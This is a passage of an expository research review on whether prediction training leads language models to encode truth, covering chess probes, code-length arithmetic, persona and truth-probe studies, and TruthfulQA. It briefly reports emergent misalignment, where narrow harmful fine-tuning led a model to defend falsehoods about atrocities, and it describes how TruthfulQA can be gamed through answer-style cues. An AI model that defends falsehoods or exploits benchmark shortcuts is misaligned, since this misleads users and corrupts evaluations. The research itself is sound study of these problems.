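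They also tested whether language models can use these rules. Each model saw one wrong answer from an imaginary pupil and had to predict the same pupil's answer to a differently worded problem. Across nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 40%, compared with 66% when the models had to solve problems correctly. Three of the larger models were also told the misconception in plain words, but they predicted the pupil's answer only 47.5% of the time. So these models could not reliably apply a short description of an error even when given one. It's hard to tell how much of this is a gap in what they had learned, because they often got the mathematics itself wrong, and developers generally train such models to give right answers, which may make it harder for them to give wrong ones on purpose.

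### The board and the player's skill

People wrote the programs in all of these studies. A small chess experiment gives some evidence on whether a network trained only on prediction will keep the facts of a situation separate from the skill of the person responding to it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million games that people had played online. The networks learned to predict the next character in strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and they received no rules or picture of a board.

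To predict a player's next move, it helps to know where the pieces are, since that limits which moves are legal, and how good the player is, since weak players make more mistakes. Karvonen looked for both kinds of information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. On the larger network, with 50 million parameters, the probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. They also distinguished players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. On an untrained network, the same probes scored 74.7% and 69.3%.

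A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also altered the network's internal activity and checked how its moves changed. When he erased a piece from the network's representation of the board but left the game record unchanged, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, against about 41% without the intervention. He then extracted a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to skill. Subtracting it cut the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it made little difference in normal games but raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Perhaps the random opening looked like beginners' play, and the network had been predicting beginners' moves.

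This arrangement is close to what the compression argument describes. The network uses one representation of the position for all players and adjusts it for the player's strength. This takes much less capacity than learning separately how beginners and experts play in each position.

The analogy has a weakness, though. The website doesn't accept illegal moves, so every game record gives the position correctly, and the board is like a fact that no text in the corpus contradicts. The errors in the data are poor moves, and the corresponding truth would be the best move in the position, which Karvonen did not probe for. His results show that prediction can teach a network the situation that writers are responding to and how competent they are. They don't show whether it would learn the right answer in a domain where many writers get it wrong.

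### Falsehoods with no truth behind them

The premise that errors are departures from the truth fails for a large class of false statements. Someone who drops a carry was trying to compute the correct sum, but someone who invents a lake monster, a lucky charm or a herbal cure was not aiming at a true statement. K(falsehood given world model) is then close to K(falsehood), so knowing the truth barely shortens the description of the falsehood.

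A remedy that pairs an arbitrary herb with an arbitrary ailment takes about 17 bits to write down if there are 500 herbs and 200 ailments. If the description already includes a complete and accurate account of medicine, in which a different herb treats this ailment, that rules out one herb in 500 and saves 0.003 bits. Knowing which plants are poisonous helps a little more, because people who eat them are less likely to recommend them. If 100 of the 500 herbs are deadly, ruling them out saves about a third of a bit. A book of 1,000 such remedies takes nearly 17,000 bits whether or not the reader knows any medicine, while a single deleted step accounts for 3,645 wrong sums.

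A world model helps encode the rest of the sentence by supplying the grammar, the names of the herbs and the fact that people with coughs look for cures. These are just as useful for encoding a true remedy, so they give the truth no advantage.

Some falsehoods of this kind have a short description for reasons unrelated to medicine. Early modern herbalists held that a plant's appearance shows which part of the body it heals. They prescribed walnuts for the brain, and they gave lungwort, whose spotted leaves were thought to resemble diseased lungs, for chest complaints. That principle and an accurate knowledge of what plants look like are enough to generate much of a herbal. Anyone who knows that the word for four sounds like the word for death in several East Asian languages can easily predict the belief that four is unlucky. In both cases knowledge of the world makes the falsehood shorter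 to encode, but that knowledge is about leaves or pronunciation. A system could compress the herbals very well this way without learning anything about which plants cure diseases.

For an invented remedy, the closest matching truth is usually a denial, such as "lungwort does not cure chest complaints". The denial would take about 17 bits on its own, but it takes only one or two once the remedy has been encoded, because it reuses the herb and the ailment. Hardly anyone would write the denial if no one had invented the remedy. When a corpus contains both a superstition and its debunking, the natural description stores the superstition first and encodes the truth as an edit to it.

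### Does the truth have to come first?

The theorem of Kolmogorov and Levin implies that the order in which a single truth and a single error are encoded hardly matters, so the last case is only an apparent exception.

The dropped carry shows why. The lengths here and below are invented, and the conclusions follow from the definitions, not from measurements of a corpus. Suppose the program for addition takes 500 bits, including 40 for the carrying step, and an instruction to delete or insert something at a given place takes 10. If we start from the truth, we need 500 bits for addition and 10 to delete the step, or 510 in total. If we start from the error, we need 460 bits for addition without the carry, 10 to insert a step and 40 to spell it out, which is also 510. Deleting the step takes 40 fewer bits than restoring it, but the program without the step is 40 bits shorter, so the totals are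 equal. If the corpus contained only this pupil's answers, the best description would be the 460-bit program, which doesn't include carrying.

The truth can still earn a place as the base when many different errors depart from it. Imagine a record of a battle with eleven details, such as the date, the place and the commanders, each taking 10 bits. The true record takes 110 bits. Ten writers copy it, and each gets a different detail wrong: the first writer spoils the first detail, the second writer the second, and so on. (This pattern spares us the bits for saying where each mistake is.)

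If the description begins with the true record, each writer's version takes 10 more bits for its one wrong detail, and the total is 110 + 100 = 210. If it begins with the first writer's version, each of the other nine takes 20 more bits, because it lacks the first writer's mistake and has one of its own. The total is then 110 + 9 × 20 = 290. The truth is the better base because each version is closer to it than to any other version. With only one version to encode, including the truth adds 10 bits. With two it makes no difference, and it saves 10 bits for each version after the second.

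A code that begins with a false version can be made more efficient. The first two versions together contain the correct value of every detail, since each writer is right where the other is wrong. Each later version then takes only 10 bits, and the total returns to 210. Such a code has in effect reconstructed the true record, even though none of the ten writers wrote it down. This result supports the compression argument more than any other in the calculation, because it shows that a good compressor can recover a truth that no single source states, provided that the sources err independently.

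Now suppose all ten writers copied an earlier chronicler's record, which had the date wrong, instead of the true record. Each writer then got one of the other ten details wrong.

| Starting point of the description | Ten independent copies of the truth (bits) | Ten copies of one false ancestor (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true record | 210 | 310 |
| One writer's version, with the others as edits of it | 290 | 290 |
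| The false ancestor | does not apply | 210 |
| The true record, then the false ancestor | does not apply | 220 |

The shortest description now begins with the chronicler's false record. Including the true date takes 10 extra bits and saves none, because all ten versions give the same wrong date. The compressor still removes the ten writers' own mistakes, so it recovers ten of the eleven details correctly, but it cannot detect the error they all inherited. Editors of ancient texts face the same limit when they compare manuscripts, because they can use agreement among the copies to reconstruct only the latest common ancestor, including any mistakes it contained.

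School subtraction resembles the independent copies. Pupils' bugs depart from one correct procedure in dozens of ways, and in the 1983 data about 350 of the tests showed either perfect subtraction or correct subtraction with slips. Those tests alone would justify storing the correct procedure. A legend is more like the copies of the chronicler's record. Its versions descend from earlier tellings, so the shortest encoding starts from an early version of the legend, whatever actually happened.

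Text from outside the family of copies can change the result. If the corpus also includes soldiers' letters and supply accounts that make sense only with the true date, storing that date shortens the code for those documents. In the example, the date is worth including only if it saves more than 10 bits on them. Even then, the description could keep the chronicler's record as its base and store the true date as a correction, at the same total length of 220 bits.

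## The cost of knowing which writers are wrong

A model that stores both the true date of a battle and a chronicler's wrong one still has to predict which of them the next writer will put down. So does a model that can add correctly and can also drop a carry. For a corpus that mixes accurate and mistaken writers, the two-part code becomes a mixture code, with a length of

L(true theory) + L(error process) + L(source labels) + L(answers given labels)

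The first two terms cover knowledge, which the code stores once. The code also stores a label for every statement, marking its source as accurate or mistaken. The last term covers any uncertainty that remains. It is zero for the dropped carry, which allows only one wrong answer per problem, and large for random errors.

Suppose 10% of statements are mistaken and nothing in the text marks them. The model does best by assigning a probability of 0.9 to the true answer and 0.1 to the mistaken one. A true statement then takes 0.15 bits to encode, and a false one takes 3.3. If the text showed that the writer was accurate, a true statement would take no bits. The average is 0.47 bits per statement, which is the binary entropy, H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), at p = 0.1.

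Each label takes few bits, but every statement needs one. A program for addition needs a few hundred bits once, while a million statements need about 470,000 bits of labels. The labels would take just as many bits if 90% of the statements were false. In the addition example with 10,000 answers, labels made up practically all of the 2,900 bits of data in the best description.

A model can encode which writers are wrong in fewer bits if the text contains clues about who is writing. In every row of this made-up table, 10% of all statements are false.

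| What the model can tell | Average label cost per statement (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.47 |
| Whether the statement has a spelling mistake, as 30% of false and 3% of true statements do | 0.42 |
| Which group the writer belongs to, if a fifth of writers err 40% of the time and the rest 2.5% | 0.33 |
| Whether the writer is always right or always wrong | 0 |

The spelling clue saves few bits because most false statements are spelled correctly. Even knowing the writer's group exactly leaves 0.33 bits to encode, since the careless writers are right more often than not. This number approaches zero only when writers are consistent.

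If writers are consistent, the model can tell which ones are wrong without a stylistic clue. Suppose each writer makes 100 statements and gets either all or none of them right. The first statement takes 0.47 bits on average to encode and shows which kind of writer made it, so the other 99 take almost no bits. For this to work across subjects, a mistake about vaccines has to predict a mistake about the moon landing. If people's errors on different subjects were independent, the model would need a new label for each subject.

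### Writers who are right about different things

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that errors do go together in this way and that models use this. In their account, sources such as the BBC or a conspiracy site are agents, and agents with common features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, share a persona. Because no source is right about everything, a model can form a general notion of truth only by connecting the agents who are right about medicine with those who are right about history. The persona hypothesis is that models make this connection, infer from the context which kind of agent is writing, and continue the text accordingly.

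They first tested this on Alpaca, a chat model built on LLaMA, using questions from TruthfulQA. A linear probe used the model's internal activity after the question and before any answer to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) was about 65%, modestly above chance. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On held-out questions about unrelated facts, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut them to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help.

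The fine-tuning result is not secure. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn to answer "no" without learning anything about truthful writers. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthfulness as judged by human raters rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on falsehoods still lowered it to 31%.

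In their arithmetic experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on equations, each preceded by a token naming the agent who wrote it. Every operator had two meanings, so the same symbol between 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). The researchers picked one meaning at random to count as true. In one version of the data, two agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. Probes trained on half of the operators predicted truthfulness on the other half better when the data contained a truthful group. Without one, the probes' scores varied widely.

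A second test included agents who appeared in the training data using only three of the four operators. When the data included a truthful group, the model predicted that an agent who had been truthful on those three would also be truthful on the fourth. Without the group, it predicted the false answer for that agent, because the most similar agent in the training data got the fourth operator wrong.

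The most useful finding for the mixture code is that the network appears to compute both the true and the false answer, then select one according to the persona it has inferred, as the mixture code would. Just after the equals sign, probes could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever agent was writing. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached about 46% and 25%.

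Researchers still use the hypothesis, though it has not been confirmed. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on it to try to design better deception detectors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains its appeal in terms close to code length: a speaker's values and style persist across documents, so a model that infers the speaker can predict the text more easily.

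### Where the labels come from

Joshi and colleagues named the agent at the start of every equation, which real text seldom does. But a model can learn which arbitrary markers signal reliable statements. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias was. One random string marked statements that agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data, and another marked statements that conflicted with them. When the model later trained on new aliases without matching question-and-answer pairs, it learned more from statements marked with the first string. The effect was small. In one test the model learned even more from statements with a string it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain.

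Models can also use style to distinguish reliable writers from unreliable ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. The model preferred facts from newspaper-style biographies to those from novel-style ones 64% of the time, and facts from well-spelled text to those from badly spelled text 60% of the time. They suspected that the model favored these styles because text written in them had agreed with most of its earlier training data. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported the facts given in one style or the other. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when both styles had equal support, and reversed when novel style had nine times as much. The model could even learn to prefer facts from one range of volume numbers of a made-up newspaper to those from another.

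Developers can also supply the label directly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address before its text during training improved later test scores. Tests with scrambled addresses helped to show that the benefit comes mainly from grouping documents by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, and that adding scores for each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. Labelling a text's source seems to help a model more than grading its quality.

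Higuchi, Nishikawa and Kawata (2025) note in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that supplying the source doesn't consistently lower the average loss. The mixture code suggests one explanation. A long document reveals its source within a few sentences, so supplying it saves a few bits at the beginning and almost nothing after that.

### A one-layer network that learns to detect falsehood

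All of these labels rely on some visible marker. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* whether a network would develop a truth signal if true and false statements looked exactly alike and the only clue was that each appeared alongside others of the same kind.

Their training data are sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from A, the set of all attributes. So if the first statement is false, the second attribute is random too.

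The saving from a truth signal follows from the mixture code. If a network has memorised all the facts and has a label for whether the sequence is true, it needs no bits to predict y′ in a true sequence and log₂|A| bits in a false one, or 9 bits for 512 attributes. The average is (1 − ρ) log₂|A| bits. A network that doesn't use the label or the first statement needs more, because it has to split its probability between the two cases. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, when A is large, the difference is H₂(ρ) bits, which at ρ = 0.9 is the 0.47 bits from the earlier calculation. Without a label, the network can't avoid these extra bits on y, which is the first evidence of whether the sequence is true, but it can avoid them on y′ by using the first statement.

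The network has one attention layer with a single head, followed by normalisation, which rescales each internal vector to a standard length. Attention combines the vectors for x and y. Training gives opposite signs to the attribute the network predicts for x and the attribute that appears in y. If the two match, they cancel and leave a short vector. Normalisation then magnifies what is left, including the network's prediction for the second subject, so the prediction concentrates more probability on one answer. If they don't match, the remnants take up much of the standard length and the prediction spreads probability more evenly. A linear probe could separate true from false sequences after normalisation, but did no better than chance before it.

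With 99% of the sequences true, the network learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false first statement. The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million sequences, and the network's confidence on false sequences fell at about the same time. The signal may have appeared later because memorising a fact can save up to 9 bits each time it comes up, while at ρ = 0.99 the truth signal saves only 0.08 bits per sequence. Making errors rarer delayed the signal further, though it still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were true. When every sequence was true, the fully trained networks never developed the signal, which would have saved no bits because H₂(1) = 0.

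Small transformers with up to nine layers went through the same phases on English sentences that the researchers had paired by truth value. It is less clear whether falsehoods cluster in natural text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues use 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as having certainly happened, certainly not happened, or something in between. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label doesn't mean that the article is wrong, because an accurate report that a strike was called off contains an event that did not happen. And on these figures, if one event in an article did not happen, the chance that another did not happen rises only to about 4%. Knowing about this correlation would save well under a thousandth of a bit.

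The tests on pretrained models are more persuasive. When Llama 3 8B completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. The researchers then took the difference between the model's average internal activity on true statements and on false ones, and added a multiple of it at one layer. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

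They also tested saved training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, by asking it to complete a factual statement after several true or several false ones. The last column gives the AUC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) | Probe AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
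| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. So the mechanism in the small network is one way a truth signal can arise, but the signal may well arise differently in large models.

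### Error in the right company

A model that uses this signal to lower its loss has to use it in both directions. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, the shortest code gives more probability to a claim that the Earth is flat. If the model went on predicting true statements at that point, it would pay extra bits for every falsehood that followed. The mechanism that separates truth from error therefore also equips the model to reproduce error when the context calls for it. (What it does when nothing in the context identifies the speaker is a separate matter.)

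Role-play shows the separation in current models. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B take on historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a luminiferous aether carries light. They used a truth probe to score the model's internal response to such period errors, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model took on the right identity 98% of the time, but its scores for the period errors moved only 0.05 towards true. When challenged on the errors, it defended them 14% of the time.

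A label that selects between two stored answers is a fair description of ordinary role-play, but other kinds of training can change what the model represents as true. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this training moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and that the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

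### Is the label truth, or membership of a reliable group?

Neither of the two main experiments can answer this, because of how each defines truth. In the arithmetic data, Joshi and colleagues chose the true meaning of each operator at random. The untruthful agents were just as consistent as the truthful ones, so the network learned that there were two groups, and only the researchers knew which was right. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know what features the persona consists of or whether those features are spurious. In the four-token sequences, the true attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. If most writers gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same circuit would treat Canberra as false. *Formality is Favored* provides similar evidence, since the model's preference between styles was reversible and it favored whichever style agreed with the majority.

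Probes on large models have a similar problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on contexts where the model answers truthfully can't distinguish a signal for the correct answer from one for whatever the model is about to output, because the two coincide in every training example. Truth and membership of a reliable group also coincide wherever the group is right. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some truth directions in models work across many domains and others in only a few, and that the general ones may have no causal role in making outputs truthful. The steering result in Llama doesn't contradict this, because it involved only statements about languages.

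Testing whether a model tracks truth or plausibility requires statements for which the two differ. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a few labelled examples that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Both "sounds true" and "is true" fit the examples, so the answers showed which one the model had picked up. Across the training checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family, the answers switched suddenly back and forth between the two, although scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Some checkpoints could evidently use something better than plausibility. But they did not do so more consistently as training continued, which one would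 expect if truth clearly took fewer bits to encode.

Sometimes the reliable group is wrong as a whole. From the 1920s until 1956, biology textbooks stated that humans have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. In a corpus from that period, a label for careful, well-informed writers would have made 48 easier to predict. Joshi and colleagues accept a limit of this kind in their hypothesis, under which a model cannot extend truthfulness to a context where its training data contain no true statements.

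## Shared misconceptions are cheap to store

Old biology textbooks repeatedly gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, so a model trained on them would have compressed them better by storing that error. Popular misconceptions are the main difficulty for the compression argument because they are repeated in the same way.

### Repetition and the size of the catalogue

Suppose a model needs 100 bits to store the belief that humans use only ten percent of their brains. Storing it might raise the probability the model gives to "ten" after "humans use only" from 1/2000 to 1/2, which saves about 10 bits each time the sentence appears. If the sentence appears 10,000 times in the corpus, the model uses 100 bits to save about 100,000, whether or not the belief is true.

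Whether storing a falsehood saves space overall depends on how often it recurs. In every row of the next table, the corpus contains 10,000 false statements, and storing a falsehood takes 100 bits but saves 10 bits each time it appears.

| How the 10,000 false statements divide up | Storage (bits) | Saving (bits) | Net gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One claim, 10,000 times | 100 | 100,000 | 99,900 |
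| 100 claims, 100 times each | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 claims, 10 times each | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 claims, once each | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | −900,000 |

In the last row, the catalogue of errors compresses the corpus as poorly as the compression argument requires. In the first two rows, each entry saves more space than it takes up, so the shortest description of the corpus includes a list of popular errors as well as a world model.

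The list of misconceptions can be long and still fit easily in a model. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, with a median length of nine words, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or false belief. A question and an answer of about that length come to roughly 24 tokens, or 70 bits at a typical loss of 2.9 bits per token, so 100 bits per misconception is a fairly generous allowance. The whole set then takes about 82,000 bits, or ten kilobytes, which is more than 160 times the length of the 500-bit program for addition. But if a model can hold about two bits per parameter, an estimate that a later section examines, a billion-parameter model has room for two billion bits, and the misconceptions take up 0.004% of it. A list a thousand times as long would take up 4%, or 0.06% of a model with 70 billion parameters.

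Misconceptions may take even fewer bits to store, because they resemble one another. Many superstitions have the form "if you do this, you will have bad luck". Once a model has stored that pattern, it can store a new superstition by encoding only the action, such as breaking a mirror or opening an umbrella indoors.

A model that left these beliefs out would also predict much accurate text badly. Doctors write about what their patients wrongly believe, novelists give superstitions to their characters, and comedians joke about them. A model has to encode these beliefs to predict any of this text well. So a model that predicts well will contain the common misconceptions, but it is an open question whether it also encodes which ones are false.

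### Why the beliefs that spread tend to be short

The figure of 100 bits is an assumption, but most of what psychologists have found about how stories and beliefs change as people pass them on suggests that false beliefs tend to be short and simple rather than long and messy.

In 1932 the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person read a story and rewrote it from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. His best-known text was a Native American tale called "The War of the Ghosts". The story got shorter over successive retellings, and readers replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, changing canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing.

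Gordon Allport and Leo Postman ran similar chains for their 1947 book on rumour, using spoken descriptions of a picture. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man on a train. In more than half of the chains that used it, a reteller moved the razor to the Black man's hand. In the earlier example, a compressor could recover the battle record only because each copyist had spoiled a different detail. But retellers who share expectations tend to spoil the same detail in the same way, so comparing their versions no longer exposes the mistake.

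In 2007, Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish formalized this in a model they call iterated learning. Each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every belief before seeing any evidence. The learner hears some statements from the previous person and updates the prior by Bayes' rule. The learner then adopts a belief at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities, and produces statements for the next person. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the frequency of each belief in a long chain settles at its prior probability, whatever the first person believed.

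A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose people find belief A easy to accept, with a prior of 0.9, and belief B awkward, with a prior of 0.1. Each listener hears one statement, which matches the speaker's belief 80% of the time. The listener adopts B with probability 0.31 after hearing B and 0.03 after hearing A. If everybody starts out believing B, 25% still believe it after one retelling, 13% after two, and 10% after four, whether or not B is true.

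Suppose people's priors favour simple beliefs as Solomonoff's mixture does, with each additional bit of length halving the prior. A belief five bits shorter than its rival will then end up 32 times as common. There is some evidence that human priors lean this way. In another 2007 study, Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky had people learn how one quantity depended on another, then used each person's answers to teach the next. Some chains of learners began with a U-shaped curve and others with random points. Within nine generations, most had arrived at a straight rising line.

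Simon Kirby and his colleagues found the same tendency in invented languages. In a 2008 experiment, people learned made-up words for 27 pictures of coloured shapes in motion, then tried to recall them, and the next person learned from those attempts. After ten generations the languages were much easier to learn, mainly because they had lost most of their words. One word might cover everything that moved sideways. When the researchers removed duplicate words before passing a language on, so that one word could not cover several pictures, the words developed regular parts for colour, shape and motion. A follow-up in 2015 found that pairs who kept talking only to each other, without teaching newcomers, kept irregular vocabularies. Kirby and his colleagues concluded that the pressure to compress comes from having to teach new learners.

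These results make the rebuttal stronger than repetition alone does. A true account can lose only so much detail before it becomes false, and anyone who checks it against the world will correct it. A false belief isn't constrained in this way, so retelling can change it into whatever people find easiest to remember. After enough retellings it may be shorter than the truth it displaces, and a preference for short descriptions would then favour the falsehood.

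That conclusion needs two qualifications. The theorem assumes that nobody in the chain sees fresh evidence, which may be about right for a ghost story but is wrong for beliefs about boiling water. Simplicity is also only one reason stories survive. Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg reported in 2001 that people were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions of an urban legend, and that legends with more disgusting elements appeared on more websites. This kind of selection gets a story repeated more often without making it shorter. It still supports the rebuttal, because how disgusting a story is has little to do with whether it happened.

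Researchers have since put language models into these chains. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories from earlier experiments on people and had it summarise each one, then summarise its own summaries. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), which describes similar experiments, lists the human-like preferences that such chains have shown concerning gender stereotypes, emotional tone, social information, threats and biology. It also cites a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues in which the models, unlike people in such experiments, had a strong bias towards producing factual information.

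The models in these chains did not learn from one step to the next, so the chains do not test iterated learning. They suggest that a model trained on human text picks up people's habits about what is worth repeating. The bias that Chuang and colleagues observed may well come from the further training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, so crediting it to compression would be a mistake without testing a model that lacks that training.

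### TruthfulQA and the larger models of 2021

If storing misconceptions helps a model predict text, models that predict better should store more of them and might repeat more of them. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to test this. They wrote questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, tried them on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, and threw out those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions. They used what they had learned to write another 380, which they didn't test first. The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction.

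An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore counts, so the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative. A human participant with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, was truthful on 58%, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Another 42% were false but informative, and many of those repeated popular misconceptions.

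Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The trend shows up in GPT-3's answers to the question of what happens if you smash a mirror:

| Parameters | GPT-3's answer, in outline |
| --- | --- |
| 350 million | You smash a mirror |
| 1.3 billion | A mirror reflects light, and after smashing it you can't see anything |
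| 6.7 billion | It shatters into a million pieces |
| 175 billion | You have seven years of bad luck |

The smallest model gets credit here for saying almost nothing. That explains some of the trend in written answers, since the larger models were more informative as well as less truthful. But it can't explain the multiple-choice results, where the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to a fixed set of true and false answers. The larger models did worse there too, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

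Tricky questions could also explain the result, since Lin and colleagues selected many of them because GPT-3 answered them incorrectly. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia with the same form. On these questions, truthfulness improved with size in every family. Rewording the original questions made little difference, and the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend as GPT-3 even though nobody had filtered the questions against them. These checks are good evidence that many of the false answers were imitative falsehoods. They show that the largest models were more likely to give the false answers, not that they lacked the true ones.

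### Later models and the flaws of the test

The 2021 trend has since reversed. Lin, Chua and Evans wrote in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) that the most capable models now tended to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version of the benchmark with two options per question. They attributed much of the improvement to post-training, in which developers train a model to give helpful and accurate answers after it has learned to predict text.

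Scores also seemed to improve with size among base models, which have had no post-training. This is more surprising for the rebuttal, because scores should not improve if larger models only become better at imitating popular errors. The post does not explain this. Larger models may be better at recognising that a plain factual question needs the answer a reliable source would give, which would be an effect of the source label described in the previous section. They may have seen more corrections. They may also have seen the test itself, which has been online since 2021. Lin, Chua and Evans were unsure whether the trend would hold on the original task of writing answers or on the new two-option version, so it is not yet strong evidence for the compression argument.

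Base models remained well below chat models with similar scores on general ability tests. One would expect this gap if ordinary text prediction leaves a model likely to give either the fact or the popular error, and post-training then trains it to give the fact.

TruthfulQA scores need careful interpretation because the answer options can reveal which one is correct. In the original multiple-choice version, several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could pick the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. The two-option version was a response to this problem. Nearly all the models that Lin, Chua and Evans tested did better on it than on the original, which suggests that they had not been relying on picking the odd one out.

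But true answers in the new version can often be identified without the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, number of negations and amount of hedging, and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. The top score on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, and in September the classifier's figure was still higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models listed, according to the paper's project page. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the classifier's accuracy and the leaderboard scores measure different things. The leaderboard is also a poor guide to what strong models can do, since the leader in May had only 8 billion parameters. An earlier study cited in *Judging by the Cover* trained a small language model on the answer options alone and reached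 83%.

Most of the signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and in no false ones, because the truth about a superstition is usually that nothing happens.

Negation could also let a model do well with one short rule, denying whatever sounds like folklore. That rule would store several hundred corrections in a short code, provided the model already has the misconceptions, but it would fail on any strange but true claim. Namjoo and colleagues tested for something like this by writing 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedges and the true answer was a plain assertion. A classifier built on the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA chose correctly in only 27% of these pairs, well below chance. After training on a cleaned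 set of 476 questions, it scored 45%, still below chance. A classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA may therefore learn to recognise only the style of a true answer.

Negation may also account for some of the gap between base and chat models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models on whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could read the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly from every model's internal activity, but the answers of several models did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers. The test used ordinary factual statements, not misconceptions, but a base model that mishandles negation will still lose points on TruthfulQA for reasons unrelated to misconceptions.

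### What the training text contains

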